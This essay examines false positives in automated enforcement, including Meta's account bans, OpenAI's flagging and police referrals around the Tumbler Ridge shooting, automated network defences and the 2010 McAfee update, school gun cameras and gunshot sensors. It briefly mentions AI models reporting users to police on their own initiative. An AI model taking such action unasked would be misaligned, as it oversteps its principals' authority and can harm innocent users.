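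When the accusation is serious, a single alert can be enough to close an account. In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts, many after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes some of their cases. A 21-year-old woman in Texas lost her account for more than two weeks and could only guess that the cause was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access for 12 days to private groups where patients exchange advice on treatment, after Meta accused him of breaking its cybersecurity rules.

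In May, Meta banned a former teacher in London under its child exploitation rules. It restored his account at the end of July with an apology, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. He feared the police would come to his door.

Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but denied any wider problem. It did not comment on the individual cases the BBC raised, though it often restored the accounts afterwards. The reversals suggest that many of those bans were wrong, but they can't be used to estimate Meta's overall error rate, because the people who contacted the BBC were not a random sample. More than 36,000 people signed a petition blaming Meta's AI for the bans, and Meta has not said what caused them. In July the company announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. Even if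 99% of those removals were right, more than 6,000 accounts were wrongly removed over a very serious accusation.

Outsiders can rarely check such closures. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, over 5,000 of them within its remit. Platforms supplied the content in question in fewer than 150 cases, and the centre overturned the suspension in about a third of those. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can only decide in the user's favour by default, and the platform doesn't have to comply. The centre also can't take disputes about child sexual abuse material, so an EU user in the London teacher's position could not appeal there. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation, has agreed for the first time to examine how Meta disables accounts.

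### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

AI companies look for many of the same things as platforms, but in conversations that users expect to be private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence. Software scans content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, fingerprint matching and blocklists. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

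Only a small number of cases get the deeper investigation. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. People decide whether to notify them, unlike when an AI model reports someone on its own initiative.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the announcement does not define the warning signs. A crime novelist could probably trigger this, but restarting a chat is easy.

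Mistaken bans do more harm, and some users say they have been banned by mistake. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, tanwe describes working as a cybersecurity recruiter and pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them. The CVs contained phrases such as "penetration testing" (breaking into a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with a standard message, which made tanwe doubt that a person had read the appeal. A staff member later moved the case to a support ticket.

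In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, software developer sergeykomlev reports receiving a warning rather than a ban after using OpenAI's coding agent to build a tool that exports account records from the developer's own system. The appeal failed, and OpenAI never said which request had led to the warning.

These reports come from the users, and OpenAI may know things that the users left out. But the mistake they describe is plausible, because people who defend computers use the same vocabulary as people who attack them. Suppose 100 security professionals discuss hacking with ChatGPT for every criminal who does, and a classifier flags 90% of the criminals and 5% of the professionals. About 15% of the people it flags would be criminals.

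OpenAI publishes few numbers that show how common such mistakes are. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports that the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures overstate how many people lost access. Neither document gives an error rate, even one as rough as Meta's "one in ten."

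### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, the German broadcaster DW reports. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account, and staff had reviewed it for both a ban and a police referral. They banned it but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to call the police. Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case, has an interest in that version. The piece also notes OpenAI's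 argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

After the attack, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. Closing an account takes away the tool but doesn't make the person less dangerous, and the company sees no more messages from that account. A ban alone did little to protect people from someone who might attack a school.

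OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, a better system for detecting returning offenders and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software.

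According to the letter, OpenAI began refining the criteria several months before February 2026. If the looser standard was already in force before the attack, staff could have applied it to accounts they had banned earlier. That would have taken much less work than screening hundreds of millions of users, because reviewers had already judged these accounts dangerous enough to close.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", and the province sued OpenAI in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In early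 December a California judge ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

### Too many reports or too few

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has also not published a breakdown of what the police found, so it could be referring too few cases or too many.

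The break-even formula can be used to estimate how often referrals need to be right. The earlier table puts the cost of reporting an innocent person to the police at £20,000. If a death costs £2 million, an attack that kills eight people costs £16 million. A referral that gives the police a one in four chance of preventing the attack saves £4 million on average when the suspicion is true. Referrals are therefore worthwhile if at least one referred user in 200 would really carry out such an attack. OpenAI's referrals for the quarter would break even if they included a single future attacker on that scale. For a threat to one person's life, about one in 26 referrals would need to be right.

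By this measure, insisting on a named target, a weapon and a date is much too strict, because it requires near certainty when a 0.5% chance would be enough. That supports OpenAI's change. It also supports the employees who reportedly wanted to call the police in June 2025, but only if few other accounts were similar. If the account was one of 100 similar ones that OpenAI banned, the chance of an attack was about 1%, and a referral was justified. If it was one of 1,000, the chance was about 0.1%, and referring them all would have sent the police to 999 people who were not going to attack anyone. The chats that the judge has ordered released may show how alarming her messages were, but not how many other users wrote something similar.

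The formula probably leaves out some of the harm of over-reporting. A police visit to a teenager in a mental health crisis can go badly wrong. People who fear a visit, including many whom OpenAI would never report, may also stop confiding violent thoughts to ChatGPT, which could otherwise steer some of them towards help. Police time is also limited, and if most referrals are worthless, officers will start to ignore them, as Axelsson expected of the security officer with 100 false alarms a day.

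The lawsuits create the opposite incentive. If the families and the province win, OpenAI will pay for the warnings it misses, while most of the harm from a wrong report will fall on the user. The company would then save money by referring far more people than the break-even justifies, just as a bank that doesn't pay for wrong freezes will freeze too many accounts.

Companies also have options between a ban and a police report. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent has information that the software and the police lack, such as whether the teenager is writing a horror story or has access to a gun. If the suspicion is wrong, alerting a parent does much less harm than a police report, but it is little use if the user is an adult, has no linked parent, or is planning to attack the family.

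OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and data. The most useful figures would be how many accounts it banned for violence, how many of those it referred to the police, and how many of the referrals the police considered a real threat. To learn what it misses, OpenAI could have its experts re-read a random sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed.

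## What happens when security software locks out users and machines?

OpenAI has people read a flagged conversation before it bans anyone or calls the police. Companies that defend computer networks often can't wait for human review, because an intruder who gets into one computer may reach others within minutes. Many let software respond first and have staff review its actions afterwards.

### The automatic responses

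| Response | What the software does | If the alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account lockout | Refuses logins to an account | The user can't work until a timer runs out or a help desk steps in |
| Blocking an address | Drops traffic from one internet address | Everyone who shares the address loses access, which can be a whole office |
| Quarantining a file | Moves a file to where nothing can open it | Programs that need the file stop working |
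| Isolating a computer | Cuts off nearly all its network traffic | The user loses email and shared files, or a server fails everyone who relies on it |

Some of these triggers use a limit that people set, such as five wrong passwords. Others combine many signals. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, for example, links alerts from email, accounts and computers into one incident, identifies which accounts and computers the intruder controls, and disables or isolates them. It can also restrict what a suspect account can do on protected machines without disabling the account.

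According to Microsoft, a newer addition called predictive shielding restricts accounts that the software predicts the intruder will attack next. An employee can therefore lose some access even though nobody has misused her account.

### The argument for speed

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes.

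Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, also works quickly. In 2022 the software company Splunk timed how long ten ransomware families took to encrypt nearly 100,000 files. The median was about 43 minutes, and the fastest took less than six. An analyst who reaches an alert after an hour will often be too late.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The interval is so short largely because the first group now often installs the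 second group's malware during the break-in. A routine malware alert can therefore signal the start of a serious attack, and Kutscher advises companies to treat it as one.

These figures come from companies that sell protection. Chapman (2026) cautions in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* that each firm's statistics describe its own clients, who may not resemble other organizations. An automatic response can save minutes after the first alert, but it doesn't shorten the time intruders go unnoticed before that alert. Mandiant's median for that period rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days.

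### What the vendors report

In August 2026, Microsoft described an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch and run more malware. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software correlated the evidence for 102 seconds before it began isolating the computer, and the isolation was complete 26 seconds later. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity.

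A response in 128 seconds is much faster than most security teams could manage, but that time is counted from the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened at some point in the 53 minutes before that. An intruder as fast as the quickest CrowdStrike has reported would also have reached a second computer before the first one was isolated. This is one case, which the vendor chose.

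Microsoft also says that it keeps the precision of these actions at 99% or higher. That would be remarkable, given Axelsson's calculation of how rare intrusions are. By the break-even formula, that precision would justify isolating a computer even if a wrong isolation did 99 times as much harm as a missed attack. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode, in which they take no action, and releases them in stages.

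The figure is hard for outsiders to check because Microsoft decides which alerts were right, and it does so partly with software, combining machine-learning outputs and correlated signals with expert classification. The figure also excludes attacks that Microsoft's Defender software misses. According to a Cyber Security News article, Defender disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month. If 1% of those were mistakes, about 350 incidents a month would involve innocent users. The article also repeats a claim that successful encryption has become "300%" less likely, which is impossible because a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

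Intruders also avoid the machines that the software can isolate. Chapman describes a CrowdStrike case in which intruders touched only one protected computer in three hours, and another in which they launched ransomware from an unpatched webcam. Microsoft addresses this by having protected computers refuse traffic from an unprotected device's address. This stops the webcam from reaching them, but the intruder still has access to the webcam.

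### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies so rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions when researchers had published so much about it. They argued that learning systems are good at finding things similar to what they have seen but poor at judging what is new. A spam filter learns from millions of examples of both spam and wanted mail, so a new message usually resembles one or the other. An anomaly detector has examples only of ordinary traffic and treats anything unlike them as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover everything ordinary, which Sommer and Paxson called the closed-world assumption. Network traffic is too varied to satisfy it.

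Sommer and Paxson gave other reasons why intrusion detection is harder than recommending books. A bad recommendation does a shop almost no harm, whereas a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. The analyst also needs to know what an anomaly means, which a detector that reports only a deviation doesn't explain. Attackers, unlike book buyers, try to fool the system. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick one narrow kind of attack and find out why their detector worked, rather than give up on machine learning.

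Later work supports them. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained detectors on one public collection of network traffic and tested them on another. The detectors were nearly perfect on the first collection and mostly no better than chance on the second. Uetz and colleagues also got unreliable results when they ranked alerts by rarity alone.

Microsoft's product uses machine learning and acts by itself across many companies, but Microsoft trains it on past incidents, has experts review its decisions, and has it wait for several signals to agree. At QNET it caught the misuse of a Windows tool called mshta, a well-known technique listed in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The case is good evidence that such systems recognise known methods in a new place, but little evidence that they recognise new methods.

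Kutscher nevertheless urges companies to rely more on detecting departures from a baseline, because attackers now change their addresses and malware too often for lists of known threats to stay current. Kutscher recommends looking for specific anomalies, such as unusual bulk requests to online services or odd use of the tokens that connect one service to another. This is close to the narrow approach Sommer and Paxson recommended.

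Their point about meaning is probably the most dated, because a language model can read a script, a work ticket and a staff calendar, and find that a strange midnight transfer was a planned backup. It can also reason about an attack that no catalogue lists. But before a company lets such a model isolate computers, it needs to know how often the model is wrong on the company's own network, which a good score on a public dataset doesn't measure.

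### The McAfee update of April 2010

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its business customers a new file of virus descriptions, number 5958. The entry for the virus W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, a Windows file through which many legitimate programs run. There was a reason to check that process, because malware often hides in it (Krebs on Security, 2010). On many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus program blocked, quarantined or deleted the file, and the computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

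The software matched files against a list that contained a bad entry. McAfee tested such lists before release, but one of its engineers later told customers in a session that a colleague had changed the test environment to match a government defence client's and nobody had changed it back, so the tests missed the fault. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010) gives this account from an IT worker who attended the session.

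Many companies used McAfee's central management tool to update all their computers. Bruneau (2010) observed in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, that the tool seemed to have spread the bad file faster and could not repair the damage because the affected computers were no longer on the network. One reader expected to visit 1,000 machines with a USB stick. McAfee had removed the file from its corporate download servers by early afternoon, but copies were already on other servers, and the company had no quick way to withdraw them.

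About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating non-trauma emergency patients and postponed some elective surgery, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. Kentucky's state police told officers to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee could not say how many machines were affected, but eSchool News' *McAfee antivirus program freezes school computers* (2010) repeats an Associated Press estimate of at least thousands and possibly hundreds of thousands.

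Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reports that the fault apparently affected only Service Pack 3 machines with a scan setting turned on that was off by default. McAfee offered to reimburse home users' repair costs and gave business customers a free year of a service that would check their security settings. CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update* reports that McAfee expected the fault to cost it at least one or two cents per share. Nobody seems to have measured the harm to the hospitals' patients.

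### One mistake on 10,000 computers

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and its security software wrongly isolates each of them from the network on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about ten people a day lose their connection. At half an hour per repair, one technician can reconnect all ten computers the same day, and colleagues can cover for the people affected.

If all the mistakes instead came from one faulty rule that fired everywhere at once, on one day in 1,000, the average would still be ten failed computers a day, and the reported false positive rate would be the same. But on the bad day all 10,000 machines would fail, and repairing them would take 5,000 hours, or about three months for ten technicians working eight-hour days. Nobody would have a spare computer to lend, and the technicians' own machines would be down too.

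A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes didn't come from a false alert, but they spread for the same reason. CrowdStrike had sent the update to its customers at once, and withdrew it after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes.

Staged rollout limits this kind of damage. The vendor or the company sends a new rule to a small group of computers first, waits, and then sends it to the rest. One of Bruneau's readers avoided the McAfee fault with such a test group. The group must include the less common configurations. If 2% of a company's computers have the settings that set off a fault, the chance that a random group includes none of them is 82% for a group of 10 and less than 2% for a group of 200.

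McAfee's engineer suggested that customers might wait before installing each update and let others discover the faults. Waiting delays protection against new viruses, and 404 Tech Support asked what would happen if everybody waited. Some customers have to install each update first, so it makes more sense for the vendor to release updates in stages, since only the vendor can see reports from all its customers and stop a faulty release.

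A company can also run a new rule without letting it act, as Microsoft does in its audit mode. If McAfee had done this on real customers' machines for a few hours, it would have seen the same Windows file flagged as infected on thousands of computers that had been fine the day before. A huge outbreak could in theory explain that, but a bad rule is much more likely. Requiring a person's approval before the software removed any file on a list of system files would also have helped.

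A cap on actions is useful when the other safeguards fail. If the software may isolate only 20 computers an hour before it must call the person on duty, a faulty rule that would have isolated 10,000 machines isolates 20 instead. The cap also helps an intruder who has really reached 200 computers, at least until the person on duty responds. A separate cap for each rule would reduce this problem. The software could also be allowed to exceed the cap when several different rules indicate an intrusion, since a harmless misconfiguration seldom triggers several.

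Keeping the repair tools working also matters. When Defender isolates a computer, it leaves the connection to the security service open and releases the computer automatically after a set time, two safeguards that McAfee's customers lacked.

### Provoking the response

An attacker can set off an automated response on purpose. Suppose an account locks for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords. This limits someone guessing the password to 240 tries a day, but it also lets anyone who knows the username keep the owner out all day. Address blocking has the same weakness if attackers can make hostile traffic appear to come from an innocent address.

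Growing delays are a better defence against password guessing than lockouts. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after each wrong password, an owner who mistypes three times waits seven seconds in total, while 20 guesses would take 12 days. An attacker could still use the delay to slow the owner down, so a service should count failures separately for devices the owner has used before. NIST's digital identity guidelines give the example of a wait that grows from 30 seconds to an hour.

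In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, Enriquez tested Microsoft's attack disruption software by building a small network with 18 accounts and imitating an intruder using many of them. The software disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which controls the others, and locked everyone out of the domain, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

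Each of these alerts may have been right, since an attacker who can act under that many identities is already a serious threat. The mistake was to act on all of them, because disabling the last administrator also locks out the people who would repair the network. A cap on the number of accounts the software could disable would have stopped it well before that point, as would a rule that a person must approve action against the last few administrators.

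Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The company recommends keeping the feature on. It lets customers exclude accounts, but its documentation advises against this because an intruder could exploit an excluded account freely. A reasonable compromise is to keep one emergency administrator account that the software can't disable and nobody uses for daily work, and to have a person alerted whenever someone logs in to it.

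Automatic responses can also confuse the defenders. Enriquez describes a case from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise Defender was responsible, mistook the growing restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. A clear message to staff about each automatic action would have prevented the escalation.

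### Moving the baseline slowly

A patient attacker can avoid triggering an alert if the baseline learns from recent behaviour. Suppose the software flags any week in which an employee uploads 30% more data than the week before. An employee who uploads 20% more each week will never be flagged, but after 13 weeks will be uploading more than ten times the original amount. Rubinstein and colleagues, in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), tested this kind of gradual poisoning, which they called the "boiling frog", on traffic data from an American research network. They found that statistical methods less sensitive to extreme values were much harder to mislead.

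The simplest protection is to also compare activity with a fixed reference that the software can't update. By the second week, the same employee's uploads would be 44% above those of the starting week and would raise an alert. The company can also leave flagged weeks out of the learning data and compare the employee with colleagues in similar jobs, since an attacker would then have to shift the colleagues' behaviour too.

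A fixed reference will also go out of date for legitimate reasons, such as when the employee takes on a project with large video files. Someone then has to approve a new reference, and should first find out why the employee's activity changed.

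## What happens when cameras and monitoring software alert the police?

When a camera system misidentifies a harmless object as a gun, armed officers may arrive expecting a gunman. Nobody can fully undo the consequences, whereas security software can reconnect a computer it isolated by mistake.

### From sensor to armed response

An alert usually passes through four stages. Software first scores a picture, a sound or a message. If the score crosses a threshold, a reviewer, who often works for the vendor, checks the item for a few seconds and either drops it or passes it on. A dispatcher then assigns the alert a category and a priority, and officers set off knowing little more than the category.

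Doubt can disappear at each handover, even if everyone acts sensibly. The reviewer only needs to think the object might be a gun to pass the alert on, because missing a real gun would be much worse than a wasted call. The next person then receives an alert that a person has "verified". The dispatcher's system has a code for a person with a weapon but probably none for an object that might be one. Officers are used to calls from witnesses who saw something themselves, and a call that started with a camera can sound the same.

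When several people repeat an alert, their reports can also be mistaken for separate pieces of evidence. If a reviewer, a head teacher and a school police officer all judge the same blurred picture, they are likely to make the same mistakes, like fraud models trained on the same payments.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County, Maryland, connects its school cameras to software from Omnilert that searches the footage for objects that resemble firearms. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice, waiting with friends for a ride home. The table combines the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with later accounts of what each person knew.

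| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software and reviewers | Flagged an object in Allen's hand and forwarded the images as a possible gun |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety specialist with the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported the original alert to the school's police officer |
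| Soon after | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Within two minutes, the three people responsible for judging the alert, one of whom worked with the police department, had decided that there was no gun. Eleven minutes later, the principal reported the same alert without going through any of them. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, describes how this happened, based on a report by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone can cause the user to miss a cancellation text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

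Officers pointed guns at the teenagers, then handcuffed and searched Allen. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen said in an interview quoted by KVIA. The lawsuit he and three friends filed in November 2026 alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four. After the search, several officers looked at the picture and concluded that the object looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Banner that it still looks like a gun to most people.

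The delay would also have mattered if the gun had been real. The first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert, but only six minutes after the principal's report. If the safety officials had confirmed a gun at 7:06, police might have arrived by about 7:12. The officials' check took at most two minutes and was correct, so the case doesn't support skipping human review to save time.

### How often the school alerts were right

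Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's figures for the two years to November 2025. Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged and forwarded the rest to the schools. Fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts required anyone to notify the police, which is fewer than one in every 1,000 objects flagged.

The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews notes that some involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Those alerts resemble benign triggers in network security, where the detector correctly identifies what it saw but there is no emergency. The lawsuit also states that the software gave a 90% probability that the object in Allen's alert was a firearm. Unless scores that high are very rare, this number can't be a calibrated probability, and it would mislead anyone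 who treated it as one.

The break-even formula shows how much the choice of response matters. Suppose that 1 in 100 guns spotted at a school would otherwise kill someone, and that police prevent half of those deaths. If a death is valued at £2 million, a correct alert is worth £10,000. If pointing guns at an innocent teenager does £20,000 of harm, that response is justified only when the alert has at least a 67% chance of being correct. Having trained staff watch the video and phone the school might cost £20, which is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.2%. These figures are guesses, but a precision below 1% could easily justify the staff check and comes nowhere near justifying the armed response.

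Omnilert argues that its software can spot a visible gun before anyone fires it. The county superintendent said the program did what it was supposed to do at Kenwood, and a councilman said officials had shown him examples of it helping to prevent bad outcomes. Neither the school system nor the police described those examples in their joint statement. The monitoring costs the county $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student, so preventing one death every few years would make it worth the expense. But the system can also miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and failed to detect the handgun.

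Allen's family suspects that race played a part, as he is Black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects, not race. That reasoning is weak, because a detector's results can differ between groups even if it has no data on race. The false alert rate for each group would be better evidence.

Several of the proposed remedies would keep doubts about an alert, or at least its cancellation, from being lost as the alert is passed on. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts (15 in this case) and having staff view them in one app. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights group representing the students, proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send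 anyone. Checking the status would have stopped the Kenwood response despite every earlier mistake.

### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector in the United States, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up a bang half a second after another is about 170 metres further from the source. With three or more microphones, software can estimate the location. The software then classifies the sound as a gunshot or something else, such as a firework, and a reviewer listens to the recording before police receive the alert, usually within a minute.

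Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts that reviewers had confirmed as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021, about 97 a day. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. New York City's comptroller found that police confirmed shootings after 122 of 940 alerts in June 2023, or 13%.

The other alerts were not necessarily false, because someone who fires into the air and drives off may leave nothing to find. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, advertises an accuracy of 97%, but that figure depends on police reporting the errors. An officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the alert was wrong and has little reason to report it. The true precision is probably between those figures, but neither method can determine it.

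Eric Piza and colleagues compared areas of Chicago and Kansas City that had gunshot sensors with similar areas that did not. Police collected more ballistic evidence where they had sensors, but shootings did not fall. The better argument for the sensors is medical. Many people who hear gunfire don't call the police, and an alert can help officers reach a wounded person sooner. The University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that this might save roughly 85 lives a year in Chicago. If a life is valued at £2 million and there are about 35,000 alerts a year, each alert would be worth about £4,800, so sending a patrol car would be sensible even if the estimate were several times too high.

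Responding to alerts can also delay police responses to other emergencies. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after Chicago introduced ShotSpotter, police took about two minutes longer to reach the most urgent emergency calls because officers were busy with alerts. Arrests at those calls became about 9% less likely. Any deaths from these delays would have to be weighed against the estimate of lives saved. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024. Homicides there fell the following year, but they also fell in many other cities, so the shutdown hasn't settled the debate over the system.

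Alerts can also affect what officers expect to find. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot at and missed a boy who had been setting off fireworks. The inspector general had also found officers citing the frequency of alerts in an area as part of the reason for stopping or searching someone there. An alert is at best evidence that somebody fired a gun at a certain place and time, and it provides almost no information about a person who walks down the same street a week later.

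### Software that reads pupils' messages

Many American schools use programs such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what students write on school accounts and computers for signs of violence or self-harm. In August 2025, the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her in a school chat by calling her Mexican. She replied with a joke about killing Mexicans, which Gaggle flagged, and police arrested her the same morning. They questioned and strip-searched her, according to a lawsuit. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little room to act on the context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

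The same investigation obtained figures from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. About a third were worth some attention, a much higher share than for the gun cameras and high enough to justify a quiet conversation with a counsellor. But the software also removed files automatically. It deleted photography students' pictures as suspected nudity, and the students could show that this was a mistake only because some had kept copies.

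The operators' best evidence is individual rescues. The New York Times described one in Neosho, Missouri, where a 16-year-old wrote to a friend that she planned to overdose. GoGuardian's software alerted a school counsellor, who called the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother. The girl had already swallowed about 15 pills, but she reached hospital in time. In Connecticut, officers came to another family's door around midnight because software had flagged text from a poem that a 17-year-old had written years earlier, and the visit left her badly shaken.

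A welfare visit can be worthwhile even if most are needless. For example, if one real alert in ten would otherwise end in a death, a visit prevents half of those deaths, and preventing a death is valued at £2 million, then a correct alert is worth £100,000. If a needless visit does a family £500 of harm, visits are worthwhile on average when more than about 0.5% of alerts are correct. This doesn't justify arresting anyone, since an arrest adds nothing to the rescue. Rescues also don't show how often the software misses a child in danger or discourages one from writing to a friend. A 2023 review by the research organisation RAND found little evidence on how accurate these programs are or whether they reduce suicide.

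### Drivers with unusual routes

In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras to read number plates and an algorithm to flag vehicles whose origin, destination and route look suspicious. Agents can then ask local police to stop the car. The officer typically finds a minor traffic offence, such as a missed turn signal, then questions the driver and may search the vehicle.

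One driver, Alek Schott, travelled from Houston to a town near the Mexican border for work and stayed overnight in a hotel. A sheriff's deputy stopped him on the way home, and officers searched his truck for more than an hour but found nothing. Schott is suing with the help of the Institute for Justice. Border Patrol's parent agency says it uses plate readers under strict policies to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. The agency has not published how many flagged drivers turned out to be smuggling anything.

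Probably only a small share of the drivers flagged are smugglers, because smugglers take the same routes as people who work near the border. Suppose 50,000 drivers pass the cameras in a day and ten are smugglers. If the suspicious pattern fits eight of the ten and only 1% of the other drivers, the algorithm flags eight smugglers and about 500 innocent drivers, so about 1.6% of those flagged are smugglers.

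Mistakes from this trigger are also the hardest to correct. The driver believes she was stopped over a turn signal, so she doesn't know to explain the trip that caused the stop. According to the Associated Press, the Border Patrol has tried to keep the program out of police reports and court documents, so courts seldom examine how the algorithm flags drivers.

### Why face matching does better

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist made for each deployment. In the year to September 2025, by the force's own count, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false, a precision of 99.5%, and the operations led to 962 arrests. Some of the other correct alerts were for people who were not wanted for arrest but had to obey court conditions, such as registered sex offenders.

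Only about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert, so the precision depends on a low false positive rate, about 1 in 310,000. Such a rate is possible because the software matches faces against those of particular people, and a person's face differs measurably from nearly everyone else's and changes little from day to day. An officer can usually catch a wrong match by comparing the faces or checking the person's identity.

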